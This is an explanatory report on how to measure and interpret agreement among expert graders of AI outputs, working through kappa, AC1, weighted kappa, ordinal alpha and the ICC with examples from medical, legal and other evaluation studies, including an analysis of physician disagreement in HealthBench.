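*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tests a service that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union. Five reviewers judged answers on seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether the answer was free of hallucinations (invented content). Reviewers of the same answer agreed on this criterion 74% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.21, while AC1 was 0.66. The researchers attribute the low kappa to the kappa paradox and use AC1 as their main measure.

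Skew explains only part of this result. The same reviewers had a raw agreement of 88% and a kappa of 0.50 on whether an answer kept to an appropriate scope. Chance agreement, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.78 for hallucinations and 0.76 for scope, so the verdicts were almost equally skewed. The figures also imply that about one verdict in eight reported a hallucination, and that two reviewers hardly ever reported one in the same answer. The AC1 of 0.66 reflects their agreement that most answers had no hallucinations, and is not evidence that they could identify the answers that did.

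The evidence is limited either way. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and Einarsson and colleagues call their agreement analysis exploratory. The "domain experts" were five social science students with a background in European affairs.

A higher kappa can be just as hard to interpret. *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that answers patients' questions after surgery. Three physicians independently judged its responses to 250 queries. They were unanimous on 245 and split two to one on five. Fleiss' kappa was 0.609, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.182 ("slight" agreement) to 0.860 ("almost perfect").

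The interval is wide despite the 250 responses because so few of them were bad. By majority vote, four were incorrect. The only breakdown that fits both this total and the published kappa is 243 responses unanimously judged correct, two unanimously judged incorrect and five split, two of them with a majority for incorrect. Kappa therefore depends on the seven responses that at least one physician judged incorrect. If the physicians had unanimously accepted the two that they unanimously rejected, raw agreement would have stayed at 98.7%, but kappa would have dropped to 0.28. Adding more queries that are equally easy would be an inefficient way to narrow the interval. The researchers would learn more about how well physicians agree on errors by adding queries on which the assistant is likely to fail, although the sample would then no longer represent ordinary use.

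Completeness grades can skew the other way, with "no" as the usual verdict. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 paid annotators graded documents that search systems had retrieved. Each annotator had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject. One question was whether the document fully resolved the query's need on its own, with nothing important left to add. This closely resembles questions in studies of chatbots, although the documents were not AI answers. Only 11.8% of the yes-or-no replies were "yes". Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

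Both coefficients, 0.411 and 0.846, correspond to a raw agreement of about 88%. The gap between them is clearer when each verdict is considered separately, which neither coefficient does by itself. When there are two possible verdicts and *p* is the share of one of them, the probability that a second rater repeats it is *p* + κ(1 − *p*). For "yes", this is 0.118 + 0.411 × 0.882, or 48%. For "no", it is 93%. Annotators reliably recognized incomplete documents, but when one of them called a document complete, another was about as likely to disagree as to agree.

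Krippendorff's alpha for the annotators' overall grades, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.571. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that this is below the level Krippendorff considers reliable, and they base their analyses on panel averages and majority verdicts.

### What to report beside kappa

Klie and colleagues (2024) reviewed 591 language datasets. According to James, they found that many papers report kappa-type coefficients without accounting for skew, sample size or the raters' expertise. Readers need all three to interpret a coefficient.

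Raw agreement and the share of each grade matter most, because readers can use them together to work out the chance agreement that kappa corrects for. A short table showing how many items had each pattern of verdicts, such as three to none or two to one, is even better, because readers can use it to calculate any coefficient they prefer. When yes-or-no verdicts are skewed, researchers should also report agreement on the rarer verdict, which is usually the one that matters.

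The confidence interval should come from Gwet's variance formula or the bootstrap. The paper should also state who the raters were, how many graded each item, which grades they could choose from and how missing ratings were handled. If it reports AC1 or Randolph's kappa, it should name the coefficient and report Fleiss' kappa next to it. It should not apply Landis and Koch's labels to these alternatives. *Move Fast and Mend Things* follows part of this advice by reporting raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and AC1 side by side.

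Three sentences would be enough to report agreement on the postoperative assistant. Three physicians judged 250 responses, unanimously calling 243 correct and two incorrect and splitting on the other five. Raw agreement was 98.7% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.86. When one physician called a response incorrect, a second physician agreed 62% of the time.

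## How should Fleiss' kappa be read when the grades are ordered?

Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the grades, so grades of 4 and 5 count as the same amount of disagreement as grades of 1 and 5. It measures how often experts chose the same grade, compared with chance, but not how far apart their grades were when they differed.

A Fleiss' kappa of 0.4 could come from experts who are often one grade apart or from experts who contradict each other. Weighted kappa, ordinal alpha and the intraclass correlation can distinguish these cases because they give small disagreements less weight than large ones.

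### Weighted kappa

In *Weighted kappa*, Cohen (1968) introduced the idea for two raters and called it "partial credit". Each pair of grades gets a weight for how serious the disagreement is, from 0 for identical grades to 1 for opposite ends of the scale. Linear weights grow with the number of steps between the grades, and quadratic weights grow with the square of that number.

In the earlier example, three experts graded ten answers as incomplete (1), adequate (2) or comprehensive (3), and Fleiss' kappa was 0.375. The table shows how often each kind of disagreement occurred, how often chance would produce it, and the penalty it receives under each set of weights.

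| Disagreement | Observed | Expected by chance | Unweighted | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (1 and 2, or 2 and 3) | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Two steps (1 and 3) | 0 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Kappa is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement, after multiplying each kind of disagreement by its weight:

- Unweighted: 1 − 0.40 ÷ (0.48 + 0.16) = 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.64 = 0.375
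- Linear: 1 − (0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.48 + 0.16) = 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50
- Quadratic: 1 − (0.25 × 0.40) ÷ (0.25 × 0.48 + 0.16) = 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.28 = 0.64

Landis and Koch's labels for these values are "fair", "moderate" and "substantial", although all three are calculated from the same grades. The experts gave neighboring grades in 40% of pairs, not far below the 48% expected by chance, but they never gave grades from opposite ends of the scale. Kappa therefore rises as these two-step disagreements are given more weight.

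The data don't determine which weights are right. *Weighted Kappas for 3 × 3 Tables* (Warrens, 2013) counts seven versions of weighted kappa even for a three-grade scale. The best argument for a set of weights comes from the rubric. On the completeness scale from the 2023 ChatGPT study, only the step from 1 to 2 separates incomplete answers from complete ones. A researcher might therefore give that step a weight of 0.8 and the next one 0.2, which makes kappa 0.55 for the ten answers. Such a choice is convincing only if the researcher made it before seeing the grades.

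Cohen's version compares two raters, but the calculation above used three. It averages the weighted disagreement over all pairs of raters and takes chance disagreement from the pooled grades, as Fleiss' unweighted kappa does. In *TripleGrader*, Lamichhane and Yue (2026) built this coefficient with quadratic weights into a web tool for grading statements that software has extracted from text. Their version also allows the number of raters to vary from item to item.

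Weighting can lower kappa. In an illustrative example from Lamichhane and Yue, three raters grade four statements from 0 to 10. They are within one point of each other on three statements, but give the fourth a 9, a 10 and a 3. The quadratic-weighted kappa is −0.32, while the unweighted kappa for the same grades is −0.08. Because the differences are squared, the fourth statement accounts for 93% of the observed disagreement. Nearly all the grades lie between 7 and 10, so the disagreement expected by chance is small. A single answer can thus produce a low quadratic kappa, so researchers should check for one before they blame the rubric.

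### Krippendorff's ordinal alpha

Linear and quadratic weights assume that all steps on the scale are equal, but on an ordinal scale they may not be. The ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha instead bases the distance between two grades on how often raters used them and any grades in between. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, calculates this distance by adding the number of ratings at the grades in between to half the number at each of the two grades, then squaring the total.

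The 30 ratings in the example consist of six 1s, twelve 2s and twelve 3s. The distances before squaring are:

- from 1 to 2: 3 + 6 = 9
- from 2 to 3: 6 + 6 = 12
- from 1 to 3: 3 + 12 + 6 = 21

The squared distances are 81 between grades 1 and 2, 144 between 2 and 3, and 441 between 1 and 3. There are 30 pairs of ratings in which two experts graded the same answer. Four of these pairs combine a 1 with a 2 and eight combine a 2 with a 3, so their mean squared distance is (4 × 81 + 8 × 144) ÷ 30 = 49.2. The mean is 134.1 across all 435 pairs that the 30 ratings can form, regardless of answer. Alpha is therefore 1 − 49.2 ÷ 134.1 = 0.63, close to the quadratic kappa.

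In Krippendorff's example, four observers grade twelve items, with seven ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the five grades are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers with equal steps. If a paper reports "Krippendorff's alpha" without naming the version, readers can't tell which of these was used.

With two raters and unordered grades, alpha approaches Scott's pi as the number of items grows. Some surveys wrongly name Cohen's kappa as the limit. Artstein and Poesio (2008) derive the correct result in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Alpha and pi both pool the raters' grades to calculate chance agreement, and they differ only in a correction for small samples. For the earlier pair of experts who differed in strictness, pi is 0.17, alpha is 0.21 and Cohen's kappa is 0.29. With 1,000 answers in the same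 proportions, alpha falls to 0.17, while Cohen's kappa stays at 0.29.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) treats grades as numbers and measures the share of their variance that comes from differences between items. The rest of the variance comes from raters grading the same item differently.

In the example, the variance among grades for the same answer is 0.20. The ten answers' mean grades have a variance of 0.474, but some of that is rater disagreement that averaging three grades has not removed. Subtracting this part, 0.20 ÷ 3 = 0.067, leaves 0.407 for real differences between answers. The ICC is:

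0.407 ÷ (0.407 + 0.20) = 0.67

This is close to the quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.64 because the average squared difference between two numbers drawn from a set is twice the set's variance. Quadratic kappa is therefore 1 minus the variance within answers divided by the total variance, or 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.56. The two coefficients differ here only in how they adjust for a small sample. *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) gives the link between them as the main theoretical argument for quadratic weights, but warns that weighted kappa can behave oddly on some data whatever the weights.

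The figure of 0.67 describes the grades of one expert. If a study uses the mean of three experts' grades, the relevant ICC is that of the mean, in which rater disagreement shrinks to a third:

0.407 ÷ (0.407 + 0.067) = 0.86

A paper could correctly report either a kappa of 0.375 or an ICC of 0.86 for the same 30 grades, because the two statistics measure different things. Readers can't tell from the ICC how well any two of the experts agree unless they know that it refers to an average of three experts' grades.

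Geijer and colleagues list four questions that determine which ICC to use. Do the same raters grade every item? Do they represent a larger population of raters? Will the study use one rater's grade or the mean of several? Does it matter whether raters give the same grades, or only whether their grades rise and fall together? They consider an ICC impossible to understand if the paper does not report the answers.

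The choice of statistic can change the result drastically. Suppose one expert grades five answers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a stricter colleague grades them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never give an answer the same grade, and Fleiss' kappa is −0.22. The single-rater ICC for absolute agreement is 0.83, because the constant difference of one grade is small compared with the differences between answers. The ICC for consistency, which ignores constant differences, is 1. The experts rank the answers identically, but a chatbot's average score would depend on which of them graded it. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, argues that treating interrater reliability as a single concept is imprecise at best.

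### Two studies that report two measures

In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three raters scored its answers from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness, which is whether the university's policy documents support the answer. They scored 43 answers for correctness but only 39 for groundedness, because a filter blocked four hostile questions before the chatbot could search the documents.

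| Measure | Groundedness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous scores | 89.7% | 55.8% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.848 | 0.519 |
| Linear-weighted Cohen's kappa, mean of rater pairs | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.894 | 0.687 |

The choice of measure matters far more for correctness than for groundedness, where the raters had few disagreements. Farinas and colleagues explain that raters often split between a 1 and a 2, which lowers Fleiss' kappa as much as a split between 0 and 2 but lowers ordinal alpha much less. The higher ordinal alpha for correctness reflects that the raters were usually close, but the lower kappa is still relevant because they did not all choose the same score on 19 of the 43 answers.

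The paper averages Cohen's kappa over pairs of raters, which is a legitimate alternative to weighted kappa, but it wrongly states that weighted kappa can't be used here because it does not extend to more than two raters. The coefficient in *TripleGrader* shows that it does.

The raters also scored a second set of answers to the same questions, from a version of the model that ran at full numerical precision. On these answers, ordinal alpha was 0.661 for groundedness and 0.643 for correctness. The large gap between the two dimensions almost disappeared, so the raters and the rubric alone do not explain it.

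Çakmur, Koluman and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini 1.5 Flash provides the most reliable content*, had three orthopedic surgeons grade three chatbots' answers to 20 questions about meniscal tears, a common knee injury. One of their scales, from 1 to 7, was for "reliability", meaning accuracy and consistency with the medical literature. The last column below converts each ICC to the value for a single surgeon's grades, assuming the published ICC is for the mean of all three surgeons' grades.

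| Chatbot | Fleiss' kappa | Published ICC | Implied ICC of one surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.905 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.659 | 0.861 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.745 | 0.957 | 0.88 |

Çakmur and colleagues specify an ICC for absolute agreement but do not say whether it describes one surgeon's grades or the average of all three. The published confidence intervals fit an average better. If so, much of the difference between 0.630 and 0.905 comes from averaging the three surgeons' grades, not from the order of the grades. The abstract reports excellent agreement in every domain, with ICCs above 0.9, but Gemini's ICC for reliability is 0.861.

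The two measures also rank the chatbots differently, with Gemini higher than ChatGPT-4o on kappa but lower on ICC. The mean scores of Gemini's answers varied less (a standard deviation of 0.39, against 0.54 for ChatGPT-4o), and an ICC falls when the items are more alike. Calculating back from the published figures shows that the surgeons' grades were slightly closer together for Gemini than for ChatGPT-4o. Skew can therefore lower an ICC much as it lowers kappa.

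### Merging grades

Some researchers deal with near misses by merging neighboring grades and calculating an ordinary kappa. The three-grade example allows two such mergers. Merging "adequate" with "comprehensive" raised kappa to 0.58, which measures agreement on whether anything significant is missing. Merging "incomplete" with "adequate" gives a kappa of 0.44, which measures agreement on whether the answer exceeds the minimum. The linear-weighted kappa of 0.50 is the average of these two kappas, weighted by their chance disagreement (0.32 and 0.48). The experts agreed better on whether an answer was complete than on whether it was comprehensive, but the single figure of 0.50 doesn't show this difference.

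Merging categories can also lower kappa. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information and checks, with checks halfway between the other two. Scott's pi is 0.80 with all three categories. Merging checks with requests removes six of the twelve disagreements and raises pi to 0.88. Merging checks with statements leaves all twelve disagreements but reduces the disagreement expected by chance, so pi falls to 0.75.

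Merging two grades is justified if the distinction between them doesn't matter to the study. A hospital that wants to withhold incomplete answers can merge the two higher completeness grades. But merging "incomplete" with "adequate" would put an answer that omits a leading treatment in the same category as one that covers every aspect briefly, and a kappa calculated on the merged grades could not show whether experts can tell these answers apart.

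Agreement must also be calculated on the same grades the study reports. If Farinas and colleagues had merged scores of 1 and 2 for correctness, most of the disagreement would probably have vanished, but the chatbot's mean score of 1.24 would still depend on the distinction between them. Researchers should choose the cutoff before they see the grades, because a six-point scale has five possible cutoffs and one of them will show the highest agreement by luck.

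### Choosing a measure

Exact agreement is the right standard when each grade has its own consequence. If a hospital publishes answers graded 3, revises those graded 2 and discards those graded 1, two experts who differ by one grade have made different decisions. It is also right for a claim such as "58% of answers were comprehensive", because that percentage counts a single grade. Researchers testing a new rubric also need to know whether experts can distinguish neighboring grades, and weighted kappa can be high even when they can't.

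In other cases, the choice depends on how the study uses the grades.

| What readers need to know | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Whether another expert would give the identical grade | Raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa |
| Whether another expert would give a similar grade | Weighted kappa or ordinal alpha |
| The same, with some ratings missing | Ordinal alpha |
| Whether another expert would place the answer on the same side of a cutoff | Fleiss' kappa after merging at that cutoff |
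| How dependable one expert's numerical score is | Single-rater ICC for absolute agreement |
| How dependable the panel's mean score is | Average-rater ICC for absolute agreement |
| Whether experts rank answers alike, however strict they are | ICC for consistency |

The ICC rows apply only if one can reasonably treat the steps on the scale as equal. Geijer and colleagues also cite a recommendation to use at least 30 varied items and three raters for an ICC. Linear and quadratic weights make no difference with yes-or-no verdicts, because there is only one possible disagreement.

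Researchers should choose the measure in advance, because different coefficients can give very different values for the same ratings. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, took 20 coefficients and applied the suitable ones to each of four datasets. In one artificial dataset, four raters judged the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies on a six-point scale. Fleiss' kappa was 0.04, interval alpha 0.10, the ICC for consistency 0.16 and Finn's coefficient 0.92. On Landis and Koch's scale, these values range from "slight" to "almost perfect" agreement.

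## How much do experts usually agree about AI outputs, and where does disagreement come from?

Agreement among experts who grade AI outputs varies widely. Published kappas and related coefficients range from about 0.2 to 0.9, and many lie between 0.4 and 0.7.

### Agreement in medicine and other fields

Sleep advice for athletes produced some of the lowest kappa values. In *Assessment of Recommendations Provided to Athletes Regarding Sleep Education*, Masur, Driller and colleagues (2025) asked 13 specialists to grade eight recommendations from GPT-4o and Google Gemini on 13 criteria each. Fleiss' kappa was 0.280 overall and ranged from 0.183 to 0.296 across the recommendations. The scale ran from 1 (bad) to 5 (good), with 0 for "not applicable", and the specialists often disagreed about when to use the 0. For one recommendation to a marathon runner, at least half of the specialists gave a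 0 for the advice on early or late training sessions and about a quarter gave a 4 or a 5, probably because they disagreed about whether the recommendation covered the topic.

In *Assessing the power of AI* (Sivaramakrishnan, Almuqahwi and colleagues, 2025), five dental professionals used a standard checklist to rate how easy 16 patient leaflets were to understand and act on. Four chatbots wrote four leaflets each. Kappa was between 0.45 and 0.66 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's leaflets and between 0.78 and 0.89 for Llama 3.1's. The same raters used the same checklist for both, so the gap comes from the leaflets or from chance. The paper calls Llama the most reliable model, but kappa measures how much the raters agreed, not how good the leaflets were. The raters gave Llama's leaflet on tooth extraction an average of only 49% for understandability, below the 70% threshold for most patients.

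In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten German physicians agreed fairly well about whether short AI answers were correct. They judged five answers to each of 200 exam-style questions, with a reference answer in view. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.612 over the 45 pairs of physicians, and raw agreement was 84.1%. An answer had to be sufficiently complete to count as correct, so the label combines correctness and completeness, which other studies separate. The physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings was only 0.208. The reference answer gave them a shared standard for correctness, but a question's difficulty probably depends on what each physician knows.

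In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) studied user stories, which are one-sentence descriptions of what someone needs from a program. Three of the researchers graded 153 stories, 50 of them written by GPT-3.5, on qualities such as clarity of language. Cohen's kappa for pairs of researchers ranged from 0.52 to 0.85 before they discussed their differences.

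In *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, four experts gave pass-or-fail verdicts on 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, but kappa for individual pairs of experts ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, so a study with only two of these experts could have reported either figure, depending on the pair. Experts who assessed AI-written surveys of scientific literature for *DeepSurvey* (2026) reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66.

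*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading open-text legal answers, found that few studies report how well their human graders agreed. One exception is *Legal Research Bench* (2026), in which attorneys checked AI answers against yes-or-no criteria and reached a kappa of 0.64. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts graded answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10, and their mean quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.49. In *GreekBarBench* (2025), two Greek lawyers graded answers to bar exam questions and reached an average alpha of 0.74.

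| Study | Raters | Items | Scale | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masur and colleagues | 13 sleep specialists | 8 recommendations, 13 criteria each | 1–5, or 0 for "not applicable" | Fleiss' kappa | 0.18–0.30 |
| Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues | 5 dental professionals | 16 leaflets | Checklist | Fleiss' kappa | 0.45–0.89 |
| Philipp and colleagues, correctness | 10 physicians | 1,000 answers | Correct or incorrect | Mean pairwise Cohen's kappa | 0.61 |
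| Philipp and colleagues, difficulty | 10 physicians | 200 questions | Easy, medium, hard | Alpha with squared distances | 0.21 |
| Quattrocchi and colleagues | 3 researchers | 153 user stories | 1–3 | Pairwise Cohen's kappa | 0.52–0.85 |
| *MA-Bench* | 4 experts | 190 items | Pass or fail | Fleiss' kappa | 0.42 |
| *Legal Research Bench* | 3 attorneys | 341 items | Yes or no | Kappa between attorneys | 0.64 |
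| *LEXam* | 3 legal experts | 50 answers | 0–10 | Mean quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.49 |
| *GreekBarBench* | 2 lawyers | 435 answers, 3 scores each | 1–10 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.74 |

### Why the numbers cannot be ranked

The attorneys and sleep specialists had different grading tasks, so the table does not show that attorneys are more consistent graders. The attorneys chose between two verdicts, while the sleep specialists chose among six grades. The attorneys' questions were also easier to agree on, because *Legal Research Bench* includes only questions whose answers are objective enough for attorneys to agree.

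Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ. In the earlier comparison of physicians' and a chatbot's advice on drug treatment, three evaluators almost always preferred the same answer. Lawyers comparing AI outputs agreed much less in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The 51 lawyers worked on 30 tasks from commercial legal practice, and the researchers deliberately kept the outputs fairly close in quality. A lawyer's preference matched that of the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the outputs, which may have lowered the figure.

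Graders without expertise can agree closely when they have a clear answer key. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the paper's authors used the official answers and relevant legal documents to grade GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes as correct or incorrect, and Cohen's kappa was 0.88. Experts can agree less than this, even after a little training, when the criteria are broad. In *Quality and Dependability of ChatGPT and DingXiangYuan Forums for Remote Orthopedic Consultations*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had three orthopedic surgeons calibrate their grading on two examples and then grade answers to 73 patients on seven criteria, including "logical reasoning" and "overall satisfaction". For ChatGPT's answers, Fleiss' kappa was only "fair" on three criteria and "moderate" on four.

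Skew distorts comparisons even within one study. Raw agreement among the German physicians was 89.1% on answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and 82.9% on answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.618 against 0.656, because only 13.6% of its answers were correct. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators graded text that a language model had extracted from court judgments. They chose the same grade on a five-point scale between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the dimension. Because one grade accounted for nearly all the ratings, the researchers rely on AC2, the weighted form of Gwet's AC1. AC2 was at least 0.93 on every dimension, but it is not comparable with the kappas in the table.

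Measured agreement can depend as much on the choice of measure as on the graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared people's grades with GPT-4o's in a legal search service. The grades were identical 56% of the time, while Cohen's kappa was 0.35, alpha was 0.70 and AC2 with quadratic weights was 0.78. The three experts in *LEXam* had an average correlation of 0.70, well above their weighted kappa of 0.49, and their grades differed by an average of almost two points out of ten. Graders of AI-built financial models in *FrontierFinance* (2026) had a correlation of 0.986 with one another, but correlation does not show whether one grader was consistently stricter.

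Agreement also looks higher when experts are compared with a panel's majority. On average, each German physician had a kappa of 0.709 with the majority verdict of the other nine, compared with 0.612 between individual physicians. Both figures exclude answers that a physician declined to judge. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, so agreement might have been lower if everyone had been required to judge every answer.

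### Unclear rules and reversed wording

Experts also disagree when they grade work by people. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same student essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation for a single professor's grades was 0.58. The orthopedic surgeons, who did not know which answers came from ChatGPT, were no more consistent about answers from human doctors. For those answers, kappa was "fair" on six criteria and "substantial" on one. Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the difficulty of grading open answers.

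Gaps in the grading rules are one cause of disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai examiners graded 15 bar exam essays by people and language models. They followed an official regulation that bases the score on the final answer and the reasons for it, but it does not settle every scoring question, so examiners have to fill the gaps from training and experience. According to Nagl, the panel's alpha was 0.36, but 0.75 where the regulation is explicit. Both values are rough because there were only 15 essays, but the difference is large.

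The wording of an item can also confuse graders. Some items in *MA-Bench* describe a mistake, so a "pass" means the mistake is present. The experts agreed less on these items, and their notes show that the reversed meaning caused this. In *FrontierFinance*, the graders and a lead expert rarely disagreed about whether the numbers were correct. They disagreed more about whether a financial model was easy to verify and maintain, which is a matter of professional standards.

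### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

These examples identify causes of disagreement but not their relative importance. HealthBench, a dataset that OpenAI released in 2025 for testing medical answers, is large enough to estimate this numerically. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation and an AI's answer and decided whether the answer met one of 34 criteria on matters such as emergency referrals and asking for missing context.

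The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion. They chose "met" in 77% of all judgments, so chance would produce disagreement in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of pairs of judgments. About 22% of pairs actually disagreed, so kappa is roughly 1 − 0.22 ÷ 0.35, or a little under 0.4.

To find out where the variation comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted this model:

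verdict = overall mean + effect of the physician + effect of the criterion + remainder

| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician component measures how much physicians differ in overall leniency. Its standard deviation is the square root of 0.0043, or about 0.07. A physician one standard deviation more lenient than average would mark about 82% of cases as met, compared with 76% for an average physician. Seven physicians stood out as unusual, but removing their verdicts lowered the share of disputed cases by only 0.06 percentage points.

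The criterion component reflects that some criteria are easier to meet than others. But when the researchers modeled whether physicians disagreed, instead of what they decided, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation.

### What is in the remaining 81.8%?

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remainder as a mixture of pattern noise and occasion noise, terms from a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Pattern noise arises when physicians react differently to a particular case, even if they are equally strict overall. Occasion noise arises when a physician would judge the same case differently on another day.

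The remainder also includes variation that involves no disagreement, because the model has no term for the case being graded. Suppose a criterion asks whether an answer tells the patient to call an ambulance, and half the answers do. Even if physicians agreed about every answer, half the verdicts would be "met" and half "not met", and all of this variation would fall in the remainder.

The published figures allow a rough separation of noise from real differences between cases. With yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the share of grader pairs that disagree, which here is about 0.11. General strictness accounts for 0.004 of this, leaving 0.106 for pattern and occasion noise. Real differences between cases add another 0.042, a little over a quarter of the variance not due to strictness.

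| Source of variation in verdicts | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Differences between criteria | 16% |
| Other differences between cases | 23% |
| Physicians' general strictness | 2% |
| Pattern and occasion noise | 58% |

About 60% of the variation in verdicts is therefore disagreement, so 81.8% is an overestimate. Differences in physicians' general strictness account for only about 4% of the disagreement. This still supports the main finding that physicians disagree mostly because they judge particular cases differently, and removing the strictest and most lenient physicians would change little.

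The researchers tried to predict which cases physicians would dispute. Criteria that call for a value judgment were more contentious than factual ones, but measures of wording and length together explained only 1.2% of the variation. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a clear difference. Physicians seemed to disagree as often within their own specialty as outside it, although the researchers inferred each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. A model using features such as word count scored 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Models that represented the meaning of the text did no better than guessing.

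Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural and that better rubrics alone will not raise it. Their data do not establish this, because the study compared 34 existing criteria and did not test whether rewriting one would make physicians agree more.

### Borderline answers

Physicians agreed most about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and disagreed most about borderline ones, so disagreement plotted against quality forms an inverted U. The researchers measured quality by the share of verdicts that were "met". Physicians disagreed on only 1.9% of cases where this share was above 94%, and on 38.5% of cases where it was below 50%.

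This pattern is partly arithmetic. If each physician has a probability *q* of choosing "met", two physicians will disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.50 when *q* is 0.5, 0.18 when *q* is 0.9, and zero when *q* is 0 or 1. Because the quality measure comes from the same verdicts as the disagreement, some inverted U was bound to appear.

The researchers reduced this overlap by recalculating quality without the verdicts they were trying to explain. Quality then explained 3.0% of the variation, down from 8.3%, but the effect remained statistically clear. The evidence is weaker for bad answers than for good ones because the group below 50% mixes clearly bad answers with borderline ones. The high disagreement in that group therefore does not show how well physicians recognize a clearly bad answer.

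### Missing context and medical uncertainty

In a separate exercise, physicians had labeled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, covering 8,526 cases. Some conversations lacked context or used ambiguous wording, which more information could resolve. Others involved only medical uncertainty that more information from the patient could not remove.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share disputed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
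|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

The odds of a dispute are the share of disputed cases divided by the share of undisputed ones. They are 0.28 ÷ 0.72 = 0.39 when information is missing and 0.132 ÷ 0.868 = 0.15 when there is no uncertainty, which gives an odds ratio (the first divided by the second) of about 2.55. In a second set of labels, for 3,230 cases, physicians also disagreed more often when the conversation lacked sufficient context (35.3% of cases) than when it had enough (25.8%), an odds ratio of 1.56.

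One possible explanation is that missing information leaves physicians to decide what a good answer should do. Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child but does not mention the child's weight. One physician may accept a general dose range, while another may expect the AI to ask for the weight first. When the medical evidence is unsettled, physicians may agree more easily that the AI should say so.

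The type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, although missing information roughly doubles the share of disputed cases. Such small percentages are normal when the outcome is a single yes or no. If half of all cases had a 10% chance of a dispute and the other half had a 35% chance, knowing which half a case belonged to would explain only 9% of the variation. Low percentages in this study therefore don't prove that a cause is unimportant.

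The contrast does not prove that adding context would reduce disagreement, because conversations with missing information may differ in other ways, including in the criteria that physicians applied to them. To test this directly, researchers could add the missing details to the same conversations, generate new answers and have physicians grade them. The odds ratio of 1.01 for medical uncertainty is also imprecise, because the interval allows for an increase in the odds of up to 25%.

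### Two graders per case

Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases, which is too few to show how contentious each case is. By the arithmetic above, two physicians will sometimes disagree even where 90% of their colleagues would agree, and will agree half the time where opinion is evenly divided. A larger panel would therefore agree almost unanimously on some of the disputed cases and split on some of the undisputed ones.

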